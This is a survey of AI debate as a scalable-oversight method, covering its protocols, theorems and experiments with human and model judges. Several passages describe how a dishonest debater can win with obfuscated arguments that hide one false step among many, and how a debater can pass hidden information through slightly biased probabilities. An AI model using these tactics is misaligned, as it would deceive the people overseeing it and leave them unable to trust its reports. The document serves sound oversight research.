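The AI under examination, called the prover, commits to a complete record of its calculation but doesn't send it. The judge asks for one entry, resets the prover to its saved state, and asks for another. The prover can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. The judge can therefore check a few entries as if the whole record had been fixed in advance. This works only if the prover has no outside storage where it could leave itself notes.

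The method also needs the calculation to be robust, so that the final answer stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human judgements behind it are wrong. (Here ε measures robustness, not the audit rate.) A false final answer must then rest on more than that fraction of false judgements. If the judge checks t of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ.

Guan and colleagues tested this using an image classifier as the judge, copied from Irving and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. Each calculation asked the classifier about many partial views of a digit and took a majority vote. Typically, about 31% of the answers could have been wrong without changing the result. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of answers the judge needed stayed between 74 and 80, with the chance of accepting a false result below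 one in a trillion. At the largest size, this was 840,000 times fewer than asking about every view. If only 1% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result, the judge would need about 2,800 answers by the same formula.

This saving makes more work for the prover. In the largest tests, the prover took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation, or 0.9 seconds instead of 16 milliseconds. The ratio would be lower in realistic uses, because the researchers had stored the classifier's answers beforehand, which made the direct calculation unusually fast. The judge's computer also does some work besides asking for answers, and this work was quicker than the direct calculation only above roughly seven million views.

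Guan and colleagues concede that these tests didn't really need a prover, because the judge could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views without help. The protocol is meant for calculations that do more with the answers than estimate a majority, or that use early answers to choose later questions, and the tests included neither kind.

Rewinding and the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues both assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse an earlier protocol that allows the judge's answers to vary. Alice states how likely each answer is to be "yes", and Bob can stop the debate to dispute one of her figures. The judge then answers the disputed question repeatedly and compares the average with Alice's figure. The number of repetitions doesn't grow with the length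 of the calculation, but even in a fairly stable case the formula gives more than 19 million, far too many for a person. The formula is designed for a worst-case proof, and a practical version could accept a weaker guarantee in return for fewer repetitions.

Holland and colleagues are mainly concerned with what else the judge learns during a debate. Suppose Alice is right that a bridge deck is high enough, and she could prove it with any of several surveys. She could choose the one that also describes a contractor's past mistakes. Hugh would judge the deck correctly but think less of the contractor, and Bob would have no false statement to challenge.

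The researchers show that the same thing can happen in the protocol with varying answers. Alice can bias each of her figures by an amount too small for Bob to dispute successfully, and so pass on information unrelated to the question. Each bias carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have Bob look for a bias that persists over many rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

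## What does it cost an honest debater to answer a dishonest one?

A judge can settle a debate by reading 43 bits only because Alice has already written out a trillion steps and Bob has searched them for a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count what the judge reads, so their measure puts no limit on the debaters' work, and neither does the 2018 proof. In the earlier debate about prime numbers, Bob has to know the correct counts. If he tested a billion numbers a second, he would need about 20 trillion years to count the primes in the first half of a range up to 2¹⁰⁰. Mathematicians know much faster ways to count primes, but other questions may have no faster method.

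The dishonest debater can have a far easier job, because she doesn't need to win every exchange if she can build an argument whose mistake nobody can find. If producing a lie takes little computing power and refuting it takes more than any real system has, training by debate will reward the liar.

### Physics problems before lay judges

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Christiano met this difficulty when they had people play the game. Their report, *Debate update* (2020), describes debates in which people who knew physics argued for different answers to a physics problem. The judges were online workers who knew much less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

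Barnes told Filan (2021), who hosts an AI alignment podcast, that debate is easier than a tree of copies to try out with people. A tree with 30 questions needs 30 people who haven't seen the rest of it, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

At first the dishonest debaters won with familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some were evasive, so each side had to state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Others made a vague statement and later interpreted it however suited them. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy saved when the statement was made, without the later debate in its context. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. Dishonest debaters could also steer the debate back to the same question indefinitely, so debaters had to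 give up part of their score to choose the next topic.

Scoring debaters on how often they won also rewarded exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. The exaggerated figure will look better than the honest one whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead.

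After all these repairs, one tactic still worked. A dishonest debater could give a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which the researchers called an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they were studying.

### One wrong step in a hundred

The recipe needs no special knowledge. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then repeats the process to defend the sub-claim. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

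Barnes and Christiano show with a little logic why the error is so hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement X that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is wrong. If X is true, the second is wrong because F is false. If X is false, the first is wrong, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition is false. Alice doesn't know whether X is true, so she doesn't know which one is wrong. She can split each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time, to get four steps with one error, then eight. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, and the error is equally likely to be in any of them.

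For example, Alice might falsely claim that a bridge will last a century and divide the claim into 100 plausible steps, one of which is false. Bob knows from experience of similar bridges that the claim is false, but he can't tell which step is. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false step. The other 99 times, the judge examines a correct step and sides with Alice, so training teaches her to argue this way. Bob would need about 300 debates for a 95% chance of challenging the false step at least once, while the judge could check all 100 steps with 100 judgements. If Alice also divides each step into 100 smaller ones, Bob's chance in a single debate drops to 1 in 10,000.

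Bob can know the conclusion is false without being able to say why. For example, quick tests prove that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of the kind some encryption relies on, isn't prime. But they don't reveal its factors, and no published method can find them in a practical amount of time. Alice can claim that it is prime by choosing some number X and saying that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could use that ability to find the factors.

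Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone. The judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is easy and finding its factors is hard, and so not expect Bob to find the error. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments.

### Why a sound argument looks the same

The judge can't reject every long argument in which the critic claims to sense a mistake. If Alice's 100 steps are all correct and Bob is the liar, he can say exactly what an honest Bob would say about an obfuscated argument.

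| | Alice's argument is sound | Alice's argument is obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says | A mistake is very unlikely | A mistake is very unlikely |
| Bob says | There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it |
| The judge checks one step at random | It is correct | It is correct 99 times in 100 |

Suppose the judge starts by thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one mistake. Checking one step and finding it correct raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. Checking 50 steps and finding no mistake raises it to 67%. The judge has to check all 100 to be certain that the argument is sound.

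In practice, the judge can't be certain about individual steps either. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.95% sure of each step. The honest physics arguments had this problem. In one example, the honest side had made around 30 claims and the argument was less than half complete. Where the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, their largest disagreement was over whether a claim was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

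A reader of their report suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that it would be enough. An expert may distrust an argument only because the approach looks messy to them after years of solving physics problems. Barnes told Filan that an AI might similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked on everything in its training data. A debater can't prove to a judge that the rule worked without going back through the data. An expert can therefore know an answer quickly and still need a very long argument to justify it to a layperson.

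The researchers hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so they knew only that their own debaters couldn't find the errors. They had hoped that debaters could guide a judge through an argument far too large for anyone to write down. The result still led them to think that the judge could trust only arguments short enough to search, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

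Amplification has a similar problem when a copy of Hugh divides a question into parts the model can't answer. As Barnes noted in the comments, it isn't always possible to tell the resulting tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### Writing out every step

One response is to restrict debate to arguments that the debaters can write out in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols for such arguments and proved limits on how much work both the judge and the honest debater must do. The simplest protocol adds human judgements to the cross-examination described earlier. Alice follows agreed instructions, and where a step calls for human judgement, she writes down what she predicts a person would say. The judge asks a person only about the step that Bob disputes, and only if necessary.

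Bob can follow the same instructions and compare his record with Alice's. Each step is small enough for him to check, so Alice can't hide a mistake, even with unlimited computing power.

Suppose the reasoning takes T steps, and the longest question a person may have to answer has length l. The honest debater's work is then at most proportional to T log T, and the judge's time to l log T. The judge needs a person to answer no more than one question, however large T is. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the honest debater does at most some fixed multiple of 20 million steps, compared with a million for solving the problem without a debate.

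Alice can also avoid writing everything down. She reports the state of the calculation at its halfway point, and Bob says whether the mistake lies in the first half or the second. They repeat this on the half he picks until one step is left, which takes 20 rounds for a million steps. The judge has to read each halfway report, so the judge's time grows with the amount of memory the calculation uses.

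The 2023 paper is also the source of the protocol mentioned earlier for questions that people answer differently. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might predict that three-quarters of people would see such a flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, several raters settle the matter with their answers.

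Tiny errors in these predictions can add up over a long calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every predicted probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The number of human answers and the honest debater's work both grow with K², so a calculation with K = 10 needs 100 times as many answers as one with K = 1. In the worst case, K is about as large as T. The protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a calculation of a million steps. Even at K = 1, the formula in the proof gives the more than 19 million answers mentioned earlier.

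If nobody has given Alice instructions, she can propose her own plan and justify each part in writing, and Bob can attack those justifications too. The bounds then don't count the work of finding the plan. During training, only the judge puts questions to real people, while the debaters rely on their predictions of human answers. Once the system is in use, no person takes part, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

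Under these rules, a careful person must be able to check the complete written reasoning. A programmer debating this way would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Such complete documentation might be possible for a legal contract, but it is much harder for a conclusion that an AI reached by a shortcut learned from billions of documents.

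*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers what happens when the human version is too long to write. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one, so the full human version has a million steps. Alice could instead write only her own 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and expand that one into human-sized steps. This reduces the total to 2,000 steps, but it also lets Alice claim to have worked out answers that she doesn't know. If exactly one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and Bob doesn't know the answers either, he can only guess which step to choose.

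The article suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of that kind. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen, gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks whether it has a factor in a certain range. Because he knows the answer, he can expose her if she is only pretending to know.

This works only if Bob can make up questions that have a known answer but look exactly like the real ones. That is hard with proof-of-work puzzles, which some digital currencies use, because even one solved example is hard to create. Alice's copy might also notice a difference between the test question and the original, and honestly say that it doesn't know the answer. That would count against her only if the test question were no harder than the original, and the researchers had no general way to show that it wasn't.

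### Putting odds on every step

A later protocol removes Bob's obligation to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced it in plain terms, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version of the rules and proofs. Alice, the prover, divides up the claim. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

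1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and offers a few sub-claims from which the answer follows.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The system draws a set of true-or-false answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
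5. Alice chooses one sub-claim to contest. It becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. At the last level, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's figure was from that verdict.

Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's. In each round, Alice's score is proportional to

s × (o − p).

Here p is Bob's probability for the claim, and o is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The value of s is 1 if Alice said the probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob's first probability favours her answer.

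Now take the false claim with 100 steps again. Bob knows that it is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He gives each step a probability of 99%, and adds that exactly one of them is false. Every set of answers drawn from his figures therefore contains one false step, which makes the claim false, as he said. Alice gains nothing from comparing the two levels, so she has to bet on a particular step. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true, and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false. Her average gain is

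0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice could do better only if she knew something about where the error was. But Bob can use all of her methods, so he would know it too and adjust his figures.

The protocol also has to let an honest Alice win. Suppose five studies all support her answer, and the answer stands as long as most of them are sound. Bob lies and gives the answer only a 10% probability of being right. To be consistent, he must give a 90% probability that at least three studies are unsound, which means giving at least one study a 46% probability or less of being sound. Alice contests that study, a person finds that it is sound, and she gains at least 0.54. If Bob instead gives honest probabilities for the studies, they contradict his earlier 10%, and Alice gains from the inconsistency. Rewards grow from one level to the next, so Alice gains more when the lie is exposed than she lost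 earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer may not be able to find the bug in tangled code, but can doubt the code and ask for tests. An honest programmer should be able to supply enough tests that the code looks sound even if the reviewer has some doubt about each one.

### What the theorem promises, and which arguments it excludes

The main theorem has two parts. Suppose Alice divides each claim into q sub-claims and the debate goes d levels deep. Let ρ measure how sensitive her argument is to errors, much as it did in Li and colleagues' sampling protocol.

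- **An honest Alice can win.** If she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest Alice can't.** For every Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly. This Bob needs a number of calls to Alice's own methods proportional to at most q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question.

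The developers can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller margin gives Bob more work. If η is small enough, Alice earns the most by answering correctly.

Stability means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, however the errors are related. When an argument has 100 steps and all are essential, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step can then make the conclusion certain to be wrong, because exactly one error might occur every time.

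This excludes many correct arguments. Suppose an honest Alice has a sound proof with 100 essential steps, and Bob treats it as he treated the false claim, giving each step a 99% chance of being correct and saying that one of them is wrong. Alice can challenge Bob on any step and be right, but she gains only 0.01, while a liar in her position would gain 0 on average. To detect this difference, the developers would have to run about as many debates as the proof has steps. Long mathematical proofs and chains of physical reasoning often have this form.

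Alice needs a stable argument only to win with a correct answer. If her argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat her, so the protocol errs by rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for human judgements, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise claims all being right. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

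Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, because the conclusion can rest on the majority of the evidence even if a few pieces are wrong. Someone then has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and Bowkis and colleagues consider that kind of judgement unreliable.

Barnes praised the mathematics in the comments on their post, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The original difficulty was telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the new protocol rejects both. Barnes wanted a way to recognise when the debaters would quickly find a flaw if there was one. In a proof about prime numbers, for example, a good mathematician can often see at once whether a proposed lemma is right, however long the full proof is. Barnes accepted that the honest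 debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with people. The main point still unsettled by any theorem is therefore whether most important questions have stable arguments.

The second half of the theorem is also weaker in practice than it may sound. If an argument has five pieces of evidence at each point, of which four are sound and a majority is enough, ρ is 2. With three levels, an honest Alice then earns at least 1/16, and one who is right half the time earns at most 1/32 + η. These bounds separate the two only if η is below 1/32. At that value, the formula gives about 1.5 billion calls to Alice's methods, multiplied by the length of the question. The formula is an upper limit and leaves out a constant factor, so a real Bob might need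 far fewer calls, but the proof doesn't show that he can manage with fewer.

The number of sub-claims matters even more. With 100 sub-claims at a time, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Alice would have to present a long list in small groups over several levels. The extra levels reduce her guaranteed reward.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but gives no practical way to build him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely, and corrects his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the correct answers, which nobody can compute for the hard questions that debate is meant for. Training would have to find a good Bob by other means. Bob also has to know whatever Alice knows. Irving said in the same comments that this is plausible when the two are copies of one model, but that a different or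 stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Who does the work?

The three protocols divide the work very differently. The table uses the symbols introduced above.

| Protocol | Honest side | Dishonest side | Judge | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | May need more steps than any real system could take | No limit in the proof, but an obfuscated argument can be cheap to build | Follows one path and settles one disputed point | Both sides have unlimited computing power and play perfectly |
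| Doubly-efficient debate | About T log T for reasoning of T steps, times K² if human answers vary | May use unlimited computing and still loses | A fixed number of human answers, or about K² if they vary | A person could check the whole written argument, and the debaters predict human answers accurately |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice answers every sub-claim. Bob makes up to about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² calls to Alice's methods | Bob may use unlimited computing. Alice can use only methods that Bob can use too | One human answer per debate, over about ρᵈ debates | An honest Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument |

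A developer might reasonably choose doubly-efficient debate for a contract or a financial audit, where someone can write everything down and one wrong line may matter. Prover-estimator debate is better suited to a scientific or medical question with many separate pieces of evidence. Neither method covers the case where an AI reaches a correct conclusion through a long, fragile chain of reasoning that it can't write out in human terms.

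### What a safety case still needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one in which developers train a model through a debate game where honesty is the best strategy for both sides. The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, before the details of that protocol appeared, because in earlier protocols a dishonest debater could force a draw with an obfuscated argument. The theorem supplies part of what the sketch requires, but only for questions with stable arguments and only if training works as intended.

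"As intended" here means that training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and Irving called the design of a training method that reaches such an equilibrium the biggest open question on the experimental side. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. In the example with ρ = 2 and three levels, Alice is guaranteed to answer more than 99% of questions correctly only if she knows all the relevant answers on all but about one question in 8,000, and has a stable argument just as often. An average of 99% may be good enough for a training signal, but it gives little assurance about a single irreversible decision.

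The human answers at the bottom of the debate could also be consistently wrong. One commenter imagined people who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones likely. Alice could then choose sub-claims that exploit this bias, and Bob would lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving replied that such a bias can spoil the result even if people examine every branch of the argument, although some protocols might resist certain kinds of error. He was particularly concerned about using debate to check AI safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

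Another gap is debaters' freedom to choose what they say. Holland and colleagues found that a debater can slip information into slightly biased figures, and that the amount grows with the square of the bias until there is nothing left to convey. Their partial remedy does not change the debaters' work in each round.

It is still unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise between real models. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that they weren't a significant problem in its debates, where debaters could quote evidence and judges could take part, but warns that they might appear with harder questions. Irving later said that most experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that ways to avoid obfuscated arguments are still being actively researched.

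The version of prover-estimator debate described here dates from July 2026 and corrects a mistake in the main theorem of the 2025 paper. The original definition of stability used the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim taken separately. Three researchers who joined the project found the error and repaired the proof.

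In the same month, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, proposed doing without the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of which tells the truth, and that nobody can be sure of either condition. In their protocols, a single AI proves to the judge that it carried out a calculation correctly. Like rewinding, this requires a robust calculation, meaning one whose result stays the same when a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong.

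In the version that involves the least work for the judge, the number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of answers that can be wrong without changing the result. This holds however long the calculation is. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs some fixed multiple of 100. This version assumes that the AI can't break certain kinds of cryptography. Other versions hold up against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the judge has to do more work.

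Chen and colleagues argue that developers can often make a calculation robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This takes more human time at the start, and it doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. They also cite a proof that no method with a single AI can work efficiently for every calculation that relies on human answers. If a result depends on 100 human answers all being right, and no opponent can point to a false one, the judge has to check all 100.

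## Do debates lead human and model judges to the truth?

The proofs about debate assume that the judge settles the disputed step correctly and that both debaters play as well as possible. Experiments can test what happens when the judge is an ordinary person or a small language model and the debaters are real AI systems.

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018, using images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels and made it the judge. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits, taking turns to reveal a pixel. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, so they could influence the judge only by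 choosing which pixels it saw.

### When is the most persuasive answer the true one?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned this game into a general model called feature debate. A list of features, like the pixels of an image, describes the world completely. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1, such as how likely a bridge is to survive a flood. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns to reveal one feature each until both have revealed N. The judge reasons perfectly from these features and ends with an estimate f. The first debater scores

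|f − a₂| − |f − a₁|

and the second scores the opposite, so each wants the judge's estimate to land near their own answer. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.

If each debater can reveal N features and the true answer depends on at most N, the honest debater wins, because they can reveal all the relevant features alone. With even one more relevant feature, the debate can go completely wrong. Suppose a bridge is safe only if it passes ten checks, and the judge gives it an even chance of passing each one. The bridge passes all ten, but each debater can make only eight statements. Alice, who argues that the bridge is safe, reveals eight passes. Bob, who argues that it is unsafe, makes only true statements about the paintwork. With two checks still unknown, the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at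 25% and sides with Bob.

Bob can also stall by raising problems that Alice has to use turns to explain away. When he mentions that the bridge stands on soft clay, the judge's estimate drops sharply, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal that the foundations reach the rock below. The judge's estimate returns to where it was, but Alice has one turn fewer for the checks. If each such problem takes three statements to explain away, Bob can use up her whole allowance with three statements.

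In some debates, the judge's opinion swings with every statement. For example, suppose the debate is about whether an odd number of switches are on, and the judge expects most to be off. Each time a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer, so the last speaker wins. A developer can check for this problem by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge's final estimates differ by δ in the model, the error can be at least δ/2, because the truth can't be closer than δ/2 to both estimates.

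Independent evidence causes fewer problems. Each piece multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the judge has already heard, so the order makes no difference and both debaters should present their strongest evidence. The judge can stop early once the losing side couldn't catch up even if all its remaining arguments were as strong as its last.

The remaining error comes from evidence that the debaters had no time to present. A short debate can favour a few strong pieces of evidence over many weak ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has two strong studies that each multiply the odds in her favour by 8, and Bob has twenty weak ones that each multiply the odds in his favour by 1.5. If each debater may present two studies, the odds are 64 to 2.25 for Alice, a probability of 97%. If the judge heard all the studies, the odds would be about 52 to 1 against her.

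Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge with limited bandwidth, who learns only one binary digit of one feature from each statement. They assume that later features matter less and less. The first accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. If the answer can vary by L in total, N statements from each side reduce the error to at most

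L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 9 statements each, the error is at most an eighth of L, and with 25 it is at most a thirty-second. A busy judge can get close to the truth without hearing everything, provided that the missing details matter little.

### Judges who haven't read the story

The most encouraging experiments resemble the game with pixels. The judge has to answer a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without being able to read it. The debaters can read the story and show the judge verified quotations from it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

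*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used human debaters, including half of New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in those consultancies to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, which an opponent can quote in a debate.

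Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, up from 60% without help, and model judges reached 76%, up from 48%. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. In consultancies, stronger advisers made judges less accurate, partly because the model judge believed its adviser about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a better-calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to debate against itself. Even with this judge, debate was the only method in which stronger arguers clearly made the judge more accurate.

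Much of this advantage depends on the judge lacking information that the debaters have. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic, questions with images, and questions about texts hidden from the judge. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge model directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

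### People with opinions of their own

Hugh will sometimes judge debates on questions he already has views about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge disputed claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters, or the single adviser in consultancies, over three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before debate to 70.1% after it across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so debate produced one extra correct verdict for roughly every two hours and 40 minutes of judging.

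The consultancies also show how strongly one-sided advice moves people:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's answer | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

A wrong adviser talked half of these judges out of a correct answer. An overseer who hears only one AI faces the same risk, which is a good reason to add an opponent. But a persuasion experiment measures how far an unopposed speaker can move people, and an equally skilled opponent may not move them back. In the example of the ten checks, Bob wins even though Alice can answer him. Among judges with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one. Debate reduced this to 8.6%.

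*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Its human experiments had 507 participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of about 100 words per side, so a judge had roughly 600 words to read. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after one-sided advice. However, the debate judges started lower than the other group and below chance, so some of them could have improved merely by guessing again, and they finished less than 8 percentage points above chance.

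Judges who were more confident were right more often. After reading a debate, 61.3% of people were right, but among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Hugh could therefore accept his confident verdicts and ask for another debate on the rest. Accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when small groups of judges voted and the votes of more confident members counted for more. Having the judges discuss the case for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy further.

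In both of these studies, the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong side half the time, which makes following advice less useful than it would be with most real AI systems. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) let the adviser choose its own answer. GPT-4 answered questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and was right on 75% of them. The 106 participants, who knew that it was usually right, spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, or 16 hours per person. They were right on about 74%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Their research even made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, partly because many of them treated finding nothing against an answer as confirmation.

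In a smaller test with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, still no better than the model alone. The test used a single exchange with a weak model, so it is weak evidence about longer debates. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a leading model that was free to choose its own answer. Hugh needs that comparison because he can always trust Arthur without hearing a debate.

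### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
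| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably already learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little and might make their judgments less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains part of this variation. In its experiments, a strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. On a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, debate beat one-sided advice by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though a simpler prompt cut one of these gains to 7 points. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

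Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held when gpt-oss-20B was the judge. Without a critic, it checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%. It tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them.

The extra computing doesn't seem to explain the gains. On the coding problems, adding a second independent adviser doubled the computing for one-sided advice but didn't close the gap with debate. Longer debates didn't help. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For a single verdict, the useful format that needs the least computing is one answer, one critique and one judgement.

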